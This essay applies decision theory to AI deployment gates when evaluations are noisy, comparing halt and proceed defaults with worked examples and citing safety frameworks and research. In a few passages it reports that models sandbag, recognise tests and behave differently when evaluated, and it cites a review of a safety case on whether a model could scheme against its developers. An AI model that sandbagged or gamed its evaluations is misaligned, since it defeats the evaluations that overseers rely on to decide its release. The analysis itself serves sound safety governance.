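# Halt or Proceed? Decision Theory for AI Deployment Gates When Evaluations Are Noisy

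## The two errors at a deployment gate, and what a default decides

A deployment gate is a point at which an AI developer or regulator uses evaluations to decide whether to release a model, release it with limits or hold it back. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. They range from fixed sets of questions to red-teaming, in which people or programs look for ways to make the model misbehave. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, run evaluations before a launch because some capabilities, such as practical help with a biological weapon, could do great harm in the wrong hands.

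Evaluation results often leave it unclear whether a model is safe, and someone must then choose between releasing a model that may be dangerous and holding back one that may be fine. There are four competing approaches. One is to hold the model back unless its developer shows that it is safe, and another is to release it unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Statisticians tend to ask first whether one more test would be worth the expense and delay. Others care less about which rule is chosen than about choosing it before the results arrive. All four approaches can be expressed in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and they share a short calculation.

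### Gates and their evidence

Under Amazon's safety framework, senior leaders review a report on a model's safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision", according to a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Most gates allow more than two choices, though. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes gradual release, restricted access and access through a hosted service among the options. A developer that still finds the risk unacceptable can add safeguards and assess again, halt the deployment, or recall a model already on the market. Some gates apply to internal use rather than public release. Developers often use their newest systems internally first, and outsiders know far less about how companies take that step than about external releases.

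The evidence at these gates is noisy, so a dangerous model and an acceptable one can produce the same result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Some models find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores. Others do worse in tests than they would elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Red teams' findings vary with who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of attack they run. More testing reduces the random part of this error, but repeating a test does not help when a model recognises it and behaves differently each time it is tested.

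Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the choice in much the same way and noted two kinds of framework that companies and governments were building in response. One triggers protective measures when new evidence of risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Both should lead to the same decision when the evidence is good, but they lead to different decisions when it is poor.

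The dilemma names two costs and gives neither a size. A gate cannot operate without sizes, even if nobody writes them down.

### Two ways to be wrong

Setting what the gatekeeper does against what the model really is gives four cases.

| | Model is acceptable | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Correct | Wrong release (false negative), cost D |
| Hold back | Needless halt (false positive), cost H | Correct |

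Both costs are measured relative to the right action on the same model, so the two correct cells cost nothing. H includes the good that an acceptable model would do, which users and the developer lose while it waits. D covers the harm that a dangerous model does before someone withdraws it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, so the same model can have a larger D under an open-weight release than under another form of release. Dangerous models also vary in how dangerous they are, so D has to be an average over everything a dangerous model might lead to, including no harm at all.

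The loss ratio, L = D/H, is the number of needless halts that are as bad as one wrong release. At L = 100, a gatekeeper would accept up to 100 needless halts to prevent one wrong release.

The labels in brackets depend on what is being tested for. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities look for danger, so a dangerous model that passes is a false negative, or miss. Drug trials look for benefit, so a false positive is an ineffective drug that gets approved, and a false negative is a good drug that the regulator rejects. Anyone who applies an argument about drugs to AI therefore has to swap the terms. Usage can also change within a single paper. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calls it a "miss" when a flawed model passes a single test, but uses "sensitivity", normally the share of bad cases that a test catches, for the share of good models that the whole gate keeps. The terms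 "wrong release" and "needless halt" avoid this confusion because each has the same meaning in every field.

Pollanen examines the drawbacks of requiring a model to pass every test in a suite, a common convention that guards against wrong releases but ignores needless halts. In one worked example, a team has 500 saved versions of a model, of which 10 truly meet the standard for release. Each of 12 tests passes a flawed version 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time, and the tests' errors are moderately correlated. If the team requires all 12 passes, the gate keeps 62% of the good versions and lets through 0.4 flawed ones on average. If it requires only 11, the gate keeps 86% and lets through 2.3. Requiring the twelfth pass therefore prevents about 1.9 wrong releases but causes about 2.4 needless halts, which is worthwhile if a wrong release is more than roughly 1.3 times as bad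 as a needless halt. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates and don't describe an actual gate, but any stricter gate trades fewer wrong releases for more needless halts, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on L.

### The expected-loss rule

Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous, given everything known about it, test result included. Releasing it costs D with probability P. Holding it back costs H with probability 1 − P. Release has the lower expected loss when

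P × D < (1 − P) × H.

Dividing both sides by (1 − P) and by D gives

P / (1 − P) < H / D = 1 / L.

The left side is the odds of danger, the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is not. The rule is to release when these odds are below 1/L or, equivalently, when P is below 1/(1 + L). This limit on P is 50% at L = 1 and 1% at L = 99. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the odds form for this decision, with an unsafe deployment as the false negative and an unnecessary delay as the false positive. The algebra is not specific to AI, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the probability form to the choice between keeping a donated kidney in the ordinary sequence of offers and routing it outside that sequence. With one error weighted half as heavily as the other, the limit there is two thirds.

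L and the limit determine each other, so anyone who sets a tolerable probability of danger also sets a loss ratio, perhaps without meaning to. A company that knowingly releases at a 5% chance of danger acts as though a wrong release is less than 19 times as bad as a needless halt. Few companies can be held to such a figure. Bengio and colleagues observe that frontier developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

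P has to come from somewhere, and Bayes' theorem breaks it into parts. The prior, p, is the probability of danger before the evaluation, perhaps from experience with earlier models, and the prior odds are p / (1 − p). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is acceptable. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the prior probability p that a model is dangerous is 0.10, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A test result that is three times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. A result that is equally probable from either has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 10%.

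Kaur rearranges the rule to quantify the burden of proof. A model should be released when the likelihood ratio is below 1 / (L × prior odds). A regulator who starts from even odds and sets L at 100 must see a result 100 times more probable from an acceptable model than from a dangerous one before releasing it. When L times the prior odds is above 1, an untested model is held back by default, and its developer needs evidence of safety to release it. When the product is below 1, an untested model is released by default, and an objector needs evidence of danger to stop it. The same rule can therefore put the burden on either side, with no prior commitment to caution or speed.

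### One test, three loss ratios

In this example, a gate uses a single test, and one in ten of the models that reach it is dangerous (p = 0.10). Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 for acceptable models and 2 for dangerous ones. The loss from a needless halt is 1, and L varies.

The likelihood ratio of a score x is the height of the dangerous models' curve at x divided by the height of the acceptable models' curve, which comes to exp(2x − 2). Halfway between the two averages, at x = 1, it equals 1. At 2 it is 7.4, and at 0 it is 0.14. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1/9, setting the product equal to 1/L and solving for x gives the cutoff:

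cutoff = 1 + ½ ln(9 / L).

The gatekeeper releases a model that scores below the cutoff and holds back one that scores above it.

| L | Release if P is below | Cutoff score | Acceptable models halted | Dangerous models released | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 54% | 0.07 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.99% | −0.20 | 58% | 1.4% | 0.66 |

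Of 1,000 models, 900 are acceptable and 100 are dangerous. With L = 100, the gate halts about 523 acceptable models and releases between one and two dangerous ones. Even a model that scores 0, the most common score for an acceptable model, fails because its probability of danger is 1.5% and the limit is just under 1%. With L = 1, the gate halts 16 acceptable models and releases 54 dangerous ones. Because acceptable models are so much more common, a score of 2, the average for dangerous models, implies only a 45% probability of danger, which is below the 50% limit.

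The cutoff moves by about 1.15 points for every tenfold change in L, which matters because the people at the gate may not bear both losses in full. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, while a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share. Suppose a developer bears all of H but only a tenth of D. If the right loss ratio for society is 90, the developer's own is 9. Its cutoff is then 1.00 instead of −0.15, and it releases 16% of dangerous models instead of 1.6%, even if everyone agrees on the facts about the model and the meaning of its scores.

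Noise makes the choice of L matter more. If the standard deviation in the example were 2, the best gate at L = 100 would halt 97% of acceptable models, and the best gate at L = 1 would release 96% of dangerous ones, so the test would hardly affect the decision. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a study of changes to commercial AI products, Schultzberg (2026) shows more generally that as measurement error grows, the estimated risk of a particular change moves toward the average risk for its class, which is the prior. A gatekeeper with a weak test is therefore acting mostly on p and L.

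### A default is a cutoff

People seldom agree on p and L. The middle range is the set of results for which defensible values of p and L lead to different actions. Suppose everyone accepts p = 0.10 and the likelihoods above, but defensible loss ratios run from about 1.2 to about 66.5. The formula then gives cutoffs of 2 and 0, respectively. A model that scores below 0 should be released under any defensible L, and one that scores above 2 should be held back. Between 0 and 2, the decision depends on which L is used, and 48% of acceptable models and 48% of dangerous models score in that range.

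A halt default holds the model back when a result falls in the middle range, and a proceed default lets it through. In the example, the halt default puts the cutoff at 0, which is the policy of someone who believes the loss ratio L is 66.5. The proceed default puts the cutoff at 2, which is the policy of someone who believes L is 1.2. A committee that adopts either default because it could not settle on L is therefore still acting as if L had a particular value, at one end of the range it was debating.

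The halt default stops half of the acceptable models and releases 2.3% of the dangerous ones, for an expected loss of 0.45 + 0.0023 × L per model. The proceed default stops 2.3% of the acceptable models and releases half of the dangerous ones, for an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.05 × L. The two losses are equal at L = 9, which is also the prior odds against danger. The proceed default has the lower loss below that value, and the halt default has the lower loss above it. At L = 2, halting loses 0.45 and proceeding loses 0.12, while at L = 50, halting loses 0.56 and proceeding loses 2.52.

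That tidy meeting point depends on the symmetry of the example. Whatever the test, the break-even loss ratio is

prior odds against danger × (share of acceptable models in the middle range ÷ share of dangerous models in it).

Here the two shares are equal, so they cancel. If the middle range ran only from 0 to 1, it would contain 34% of acceptable models and 14% of dangerous ones, and halting would be the better default only if L were above about 22.6. If it ran from 1 to 2, the shares would reverse, and an L of 3.6 would be enough. The threshold would also change if results were more scattered in one group than in the other. The formula is the expected-loss rule applied to a coarser piece of evidence, the fact that the result was ambiguous. An ambiguous result can count for or against a model, depending on whether acceptable or dangerous models produce such results more often.

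A default also treats scores of 0.1 and 1.9 alike, although the odds of danger are 37 times as high at 1.9. At L = 9, either default has an expected loss of 0.47 per model, compared with 0.29 for a cutoff at 1.

### When nobody needs a default

Someone who has p, L and the likelihoods does not need a default. Each score gives a posterior probability of danger, L sets the limit above which to halt, and comparing the two gives the decision. This works even when the result leaves the danger uncertain. A 4% probability of danger calls for release at L = 9 and for a halt at L = 100. The middle range exists only when people disagree about the inputs, or when one person cannot say what they are.

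People who disagree about the inputs can still make the same decisions, because the cutoff depends on L and the prior odds only through their product. Someone who puts p at 0.10 and L at 9 would release and halt exactly the same models as a colleague who puts p at 0.01 and L at 99, since the product is 1 in both cases.

Often, though, the disputes do not cancel out. L is partly a value judgment about whose losses count and how much a rare catastrophe should weigh against a common inconvenience, and no evaluation can settle it. The prior is a question of fact, but there is little history from which to estimate it. The likelihoods may be the weakest of the three, because they require knowing how a truly dangerous model would have scored. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds at which developers say a model's hacking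 ability becomes too risky. Many rested on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios alone, with weak links to empirical evidence. The paper proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that combine test results with other information and that analysts can update as more arrives. Such a network could narrow the disagreement over P but would not resolve the one over L.

A default also matters when the gatekeeper has a third action. In Schultzberg's rule for product changes, the default is an experiment on live users. A team ships a change if the probability that it does no good is below a chosen limit, drops it if the probability that it does good is below the same limit, and otherwise runs the experiment. An illustrative version of the rule, applied to 183 past interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, sent all of them to the experiment because offline results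 predicted live effects so weakly. That outcome is acceptable for a product team, but if a model might help someone build a weapon, an experiment on live users is itself a small release. The gatekeeper can also run further tests without releasing the model, but these are useful only if a new result could change the decision. Another option is to release the model to fewer people or with stronger safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

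Adding a third action, to run further tests, does not remove the need for a default. The tests take weeks or months, and the default determines whether the model is in use during that time.

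## The case for halting unless safety is shown

Supporters of a halt default want to keep a model out of use while its safety is in doubt. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that coming powerful systems cannot be considered "safe unless proven unsafe", because current tests easily miss problems and governments may take too long to build the expertise to find them. They would therefore put the burden of proof on developers, who know their own systems best. Developers would have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, which is a lower bar than proving that nothing can go wrong.

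### What a developer would have to show

The usual way to show that a system is safe is a safety case, which engineers developed for systems whose failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given setting. Six industries in the UK present safety evidence this way, according to *Safety Cases* (2024), which adapts the method to advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and the scope within which the case holds.

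*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* summarises the three forms that a safety argument for a frontier model usually takes. The developer can argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument can be enough for a current system, but a developer whose model has become much more capable will need one of the other two.

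The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes halting the default. The code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They then assess the model against these criteria with a safety margin. They may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. A signatory that goes ahead reports to the EU's AI Office its reasons and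 the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

Under this rule, a developer may not release a model if it cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable, so a model with results in the middle range is held back. The rule covers development and use as well as sale.

The safety margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. Suppose that in the running example the test draws out too little from dangerous models, so they score 1.5 on average instead of 2. At L = 9, the best cutoff falls from 1.00 to 0.75. A gatekeeper who kept it at 1.00 would release 31% of dangerous models, about twice the 16% originally calculated. This margin corrects for flaws in the evidence. Lowering the cutoff further because the harm would be terrible would count the stakes twice, since L already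 includes them.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that outsiders should help set the limits. Several companies had by then reported models close to their own risk thresholds, and the paper concludes that "we must learn how to say no to future AI releases". Food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products' safety, and Newman and colleagues see no reason to treat AI companies differently.

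### Unequal stakes

One argument for this position follows from the expected-loss rule, which holds back an untested model whenever L times the prior odds is above 1. In the running example, that means any L above 9. Release then depends on the evaluation result, which at L = 100 must be at least 11 times more probable from an acceptable model than from a dangerous one.

At L = 100, the gatekeeper would have to be more than 99% sure that an untested model was acceptable before releasing it. That is a lot of confidence to have in a system with new capabilities and no record of use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also believe that L is large, writing that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". However, they are discussing society's preparations in general and give no figure for a single release.

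Supporters of halting also point out that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A clean result may therefore have a likelihood ratio only a little below 1, leaving the odds of danger almost unchanged. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Richard Feynman's remarks on the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals on earlier flights that ended safely. Feynman argued that this earlier success guaranteed nothing while nobody understood the erosion. A safe landing was almost as probable with unsound seals as with sound ones, so it was weak evidence that the seals were sound.

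Wasil and colleagues would therefore ask for more than good behaviour in tests. They want evidence from inside the model that its developer understands how it reaches its outputs, along with evidence about how the developer trained it, protects its systems and prepares for emergencies. They acknowledge that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

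The same reasoning can favour release. A minor update to a model with a long safe record might have a prior of 0.1%, so at L = 100 the product is only 0.1. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues accept this kind of limit, since they want the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and little bureaucracy for small, predictable ones.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Another argument for halting holds even when a release looks worthwhile on average. It comes from environmental economics, where the standard problem is whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied this choice independently. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forest. A planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will choose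 the irreversible option too often, because the calculation ignores what the planner could learn by waiting. Economists call the value of that learning quasi-option value.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is acceptable, it brings a benefit of 1 in the first period and 9 in the second. If it is dangerous, releasing it does irreversible harm of 100 and brings no benefit. The gatekeeper will learn whether the model is dangerous at the end of the first period, whether or not it is in use.

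| | Model is acceptable (95%) | Model is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 + 9 = 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait one period, then release if acceptable | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth almost twice as much as releasing now, because it avoids an expected harm of 5 and gives up an expected benefit of only 0.95. A gatekeeper who compares releasing now only with never releasing will still approve the model, because releasing now is worth 4.5 and never releasing is worth 0.

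The general rule takes two lines. Let b₁ and b₂ be the benefits in the two periods, and D the harm. Releasing now is better than waiting when

(1 − p)(b₁ + b₂) − pD > (1 − p)b₂.

The second-period benefit appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(1 − p)b₁ > pD.

Only the first period's benefit counts against the full expected harm, because the gatekeeper can still collect the later benefit after waiting. This also changes the loss ratio. A gatekeeper who thinks a halt is final sets H at 10, which makes L = 10 and allows release if the probability of danger is below 9.1%. A gatekeeper who can revisit the decision sets H at 1, the loss from one period's delay, which makes L = 100 and lowers the limit to 0.99%. At the example's 5% probability of danger, the first gatekeeper releases the model and the second halts, even though they agree on every fact about it.

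Economists measure quasi-option value in two ways. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing. A gatekeeper who learned nothing would still release in the second period, for an expected value of 3.55. Learning raises that to 8.55, so the information is worth 5. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments, which here gives 8.55 − 4.5 = 4.05. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that Fisher and Hanemann's measure has the same form as the value of an option to postpone an investment. Their measure is the expected value of the best choice made after learning the facts, minus the value of the best choice made before. It is never negative and does not depend on risk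 aversion, so a gatekeeper who cares only about averages has the same reason to wait.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. If the benefits in the example were 6 in the first period and 4 in the second, releasing now would be worth 4.5 and waiting 3.8. With total benefits fixed at 10, releasing now is better if the first period's benefit exceeds about 5.3.

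The OECD chapter also notes that delay gains nothing if the gatekeeper cannot learn from it. Suppose there is some chance that the first period settles the question, and that otherwise the gatekeeper learns nothing. Waiting is then the better choice only if that chance is above 19%. Six months without a useful test would not meet that threshold. Fisher and Hanemann add that the case for taking part of the irreversible step is stronger if only that step can produce the information.

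The argument also requires that the harm be hard to undo. If a developer could limit the harm to 10 by withdrawing the model at the end of the first period, releasing now would be worth 9, which is better than waiting. The two choices are equal when the harm done before withdrawal is 19. The argument is therefore strongest for open-weight models and weaker for a hosted service that its operator can shut off, unless great harm could happen within days.

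Few people have tried to estimate quasi-option value, so its practical importance is uncertain. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. At a deployment gate, disagreement about the size of D may likewise matter more than quasi-option value.

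### A standard that a safe model could meet

The main worry about the halt default is that a large enough L stops every model forever. In the running example, however, better evidence lets many more acceptable models pass. The table shows the share of acceptable models that pass when the gate uses the best cutoff for a single test, or for the average of several equally good tests with independent errors.

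| L | One test | Four tests | Nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 79% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 60% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 37% | 93% |

At L = 100,000, a gate that uses a single test passes about one acceptable model in 8,000, which is effectively a ban. With nine independent tests, it passes 93% of acceptable models. Independence is a demanding assumption, since a model that recognises one test may well recognise the others, but the calculation shows that a very strict standard need not be impossible to meet. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues add that it is easier to show that a system is safe when its capabilities are limited, so weaker models should pass with modest evidence.

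No amount of testing helps if L has no upper limit. Finite evidence leaves some probability of danger, and somebody can always propose a D large enough to justify halting. If a critic imagines a harm equal to a trillion needless halts, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is as bad in expectation as 1,000 needless halts. If new evidence makes the harm ten times less probable, the critic can imagine one ten times worse, so the decision depends on the largest harm anyone imagines.

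Wasil and colleagues avoid this by having a regulator state the tolerable risk in advance. Their illustrative figures are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. If we read these as limits on the probability that a model is dangerous, they imply loss ratios of 99,999 and 999. Similarly, designers of American nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, so even nuclear regulators accept some chance of a very serious accident.

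A fixed tolerance imposes a cap on L. If one limit covers a whole category, the gate treats an attack that kills a thousand people and one that kills ten million alike, although minimizing expected loss would require far more evidence that the second won't happen. Several limits for different severities would reduce the problem. Supporters of halting don't have to rely on extreme numbers. In the two-period example, the harm is only ten times the total benefit, and waiting is still the better choice.

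Existing rules mostly lack such a number. The European chapter tells signatories to set and justify their own acceptance criteria, so two companies could follow it with very different loss ratios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists consistency between developers' criteria as an unsolved question. Jackson and colleagues call for thresholds that are clear, based on evidence, usable in practice and quantitative even where the estimates are uncertain.

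If the halt default has no stated standard for safety cases, an opponent can reject every case as insufficient and a developer can declare any case sufficient. It can also be unclear whether a safety case affected a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The review could not establish whether the company had used the document in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research.

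### Models that stay inside the company

A model can still do harm if its release is halted, because staff may go on using it and a thief could copy it. If a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm if released and 30 if its developer kept it unreleased, halting prevents only 70, so D should be 70. Using 100 would overstate the benefit of halting by about 43%.

The reply is to extend the gate to what happens before release. The European rule applies to both development and use, so a signatory that cannot show that the risks are acceptable has to address them before continuing with either. Signatories must also protect a model against theft and unauthorised release, including by insiders, until they publish its parameters or securely delete it. This security requirement does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download, since stealing it would add little. SB-53,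 a California law on frontier developers, requires the largest companies to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. These measures make a halt more effective but more burdensome, because a developer that stops using a model internally also loses its help with research and programming.

### Halting, or releasing with limits

Few supporters of halting by default expect a complete stop to be the usual outcome. Newman and colleagues define their thresholds as the point where a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and the European chapter lists ways to open access in stages. A developer can admit only vetted users at first, widen access as monitoring shows how they use the model, and keep the parameters private. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with additional protections instead of withholding it.

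Limited release is a third option. Let r be the share of D that remains despite the limits, and s the share of H that users and the developer lose because of them. Limited release has a lower expected loss than full release when the odds of danger are above s / ((1 − r)L), and a lower expected loss than a complete halt when the odds are below (1 − s) / (rL).

Suppose the safeguards remove 90% of the harm and 20% of the benefit, and L = 100. Limited release is then the best choice for any probability of danger between 0.2% and 7.4%. Without that option, the gatekeeper would have to stop every model whose probability of danger is above 0.99%. In the running example, adding limited release reduces the share of acceptable models that the gate stops completely from 58% to 20%, and the expected loss per model from 0.66 to 0.43. However, 12% of dangerous models get a limited release, whereas without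 that option the gate would have let through only 1.4% of them, but with no safeguards.

The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they remove only half of the harm, a complete halt becomes the better choice above 1.6%, close to the limit that applied without a third option. A policy that halts by default but allows deployment with safeguards therefore needs evidence about the safeguards as well as the model. Evidence about safeguards is also noisy, particularly when attackers can keep adapting after the developer has finished testing.

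## The case for proceeding unless danger is shown

Under a proceed default, a developer may release a model it cannot prove safe, and anyone who wants to stop the release has to show that the model is dangerous. American regulators often work this way. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts the EU's precautionary laws with an American preference for regulating only after harms or market failures appear. Narayanan and Kapoor think judging risks in advance suits AI poorly because the risks are so hard to establish before deployment.

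The expected-loss rule favours releasing an untested model when L times the prior odds is below 1. Supporters of proceeding argue that this product is smaller than it looks because needless halts cause greater losses than their opponents admit, few models are dangerous, and holding one model back prevents little harm if rivals will release something similar.

### Pricing a needless halt

H is easy to underestimate because nobody can name the people who would have benefited from a model its developer never released. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) estimated the harm from each type of error using public health statistics, then calculated how strict the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should be.

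Drug trials customarily give an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Approving an ineffective drug is like wrongly releasing an AI system, and rejecting an effective one is like needlessly halting a release. Montazerhodjat and Lo make the worst-case assumption that an ineffective drug also has harmful side effects.

They take the severity of each disease from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010:

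severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

The study weights each year lived with a condition from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, which is as bad as death. Rejecting an effective drug causes each patient a loss equal to the severity of the untreated disease. Approving an ineffective drug causes each patient a loss of 0.07, the figure the same formula gives for the adverse effects of medical treatment. The loss ratio is therefore 0.07 divided by the severity.

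The calculation also includes the harm from the trial itself, because patients in it may take a useless drug and every extra patient delays an effective drug for everybody else. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume a 50% chance that the drug works, then look for the trial size and pass mark that minimise the expected loss.

| Disease | Severity | Loss ratio | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Patients per group |
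|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, the best error level is 27.9%, about eleven times the customary one. By the paper's formulas, a trial with 1,027 patients in each group would reject about 19% of effective drugs at the customary threshold and 1.2% at the looser one. The looser threshold also approves far more ineffective drugs, but for patients this ill, missing a drug that works is ten times as bad as taking one that doesn't. The looser threshold's expected loss from the two errors is about a fifth of the customary threshold's.

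Under the same method, the customary threshold of 2.5% is too lax for prostate cancer. Of the 25 diseases in the study, 20 need a looser threshold and five need a stricter one. The method therefore supports neither default, but it shows that a single threshold for every case must be wrong for most of them, and that the error can be large.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculate how severe a disease would have to be for the customary 2.5% trial to be the best possible one. For a trial with an 85% or 90% chance of passing an effective drug, the severity is 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25.

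The results are sensitive to the prior. If the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best error level rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Medical device makers already use Bayesian methods extensively, which Montazerhodjat and Lo attribute mainly to FDA support and priors based on hard evidence. AI developers have no comparable basis for a prior on a new model.

The objection to applying this to AI is that drug harms are bounded and observable. On the severity scale, a drug that killed everyone who took it would score 1 per patient. For chronic kidney disease, the mildest of the 25 at 0.04, L would then be 25. No similar limit applies to a model that helps somebody start an epidemic, because most of the victims would never have used it. Health statisticians also count the adverse effects of treatment, but nobody has counted the harm from dangerous models. A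 supporter of proceeding can use the same method but has to defend a separate estimate of D.

### People who die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he thinks could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He objects to comparing its launch to Russian roulette because not launching is also dangerous, with about 170,000 people dying every day. He instead compares launching to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

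His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The larger figure is the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's death rate indefinitely. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. A wrong release costs each person 40 years and a needless halt costs 1,360, so L is only 0.03. If success added 20 years instead of 1,360, L would be 2 and the limit would fall to 33%.

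These limits are so high partly because the only alternative is never to launch. Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk, and g the fraction by which the risk falls each year. With k = −ln(1 − g), the best launch time is

t = (1/k) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

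or immediately if that is negative. Put another way, the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
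| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delaying a launch is worthwhile as long as further reductions in risk are expected to save more lives than are lost while waiting. In the model, if safety research achieves nothing, it is best to launch immediately even at a 50% risk, because delay only adds deaths. If research halves the risk every year and the initial risk is 20%, it is best to wait two and a half years.

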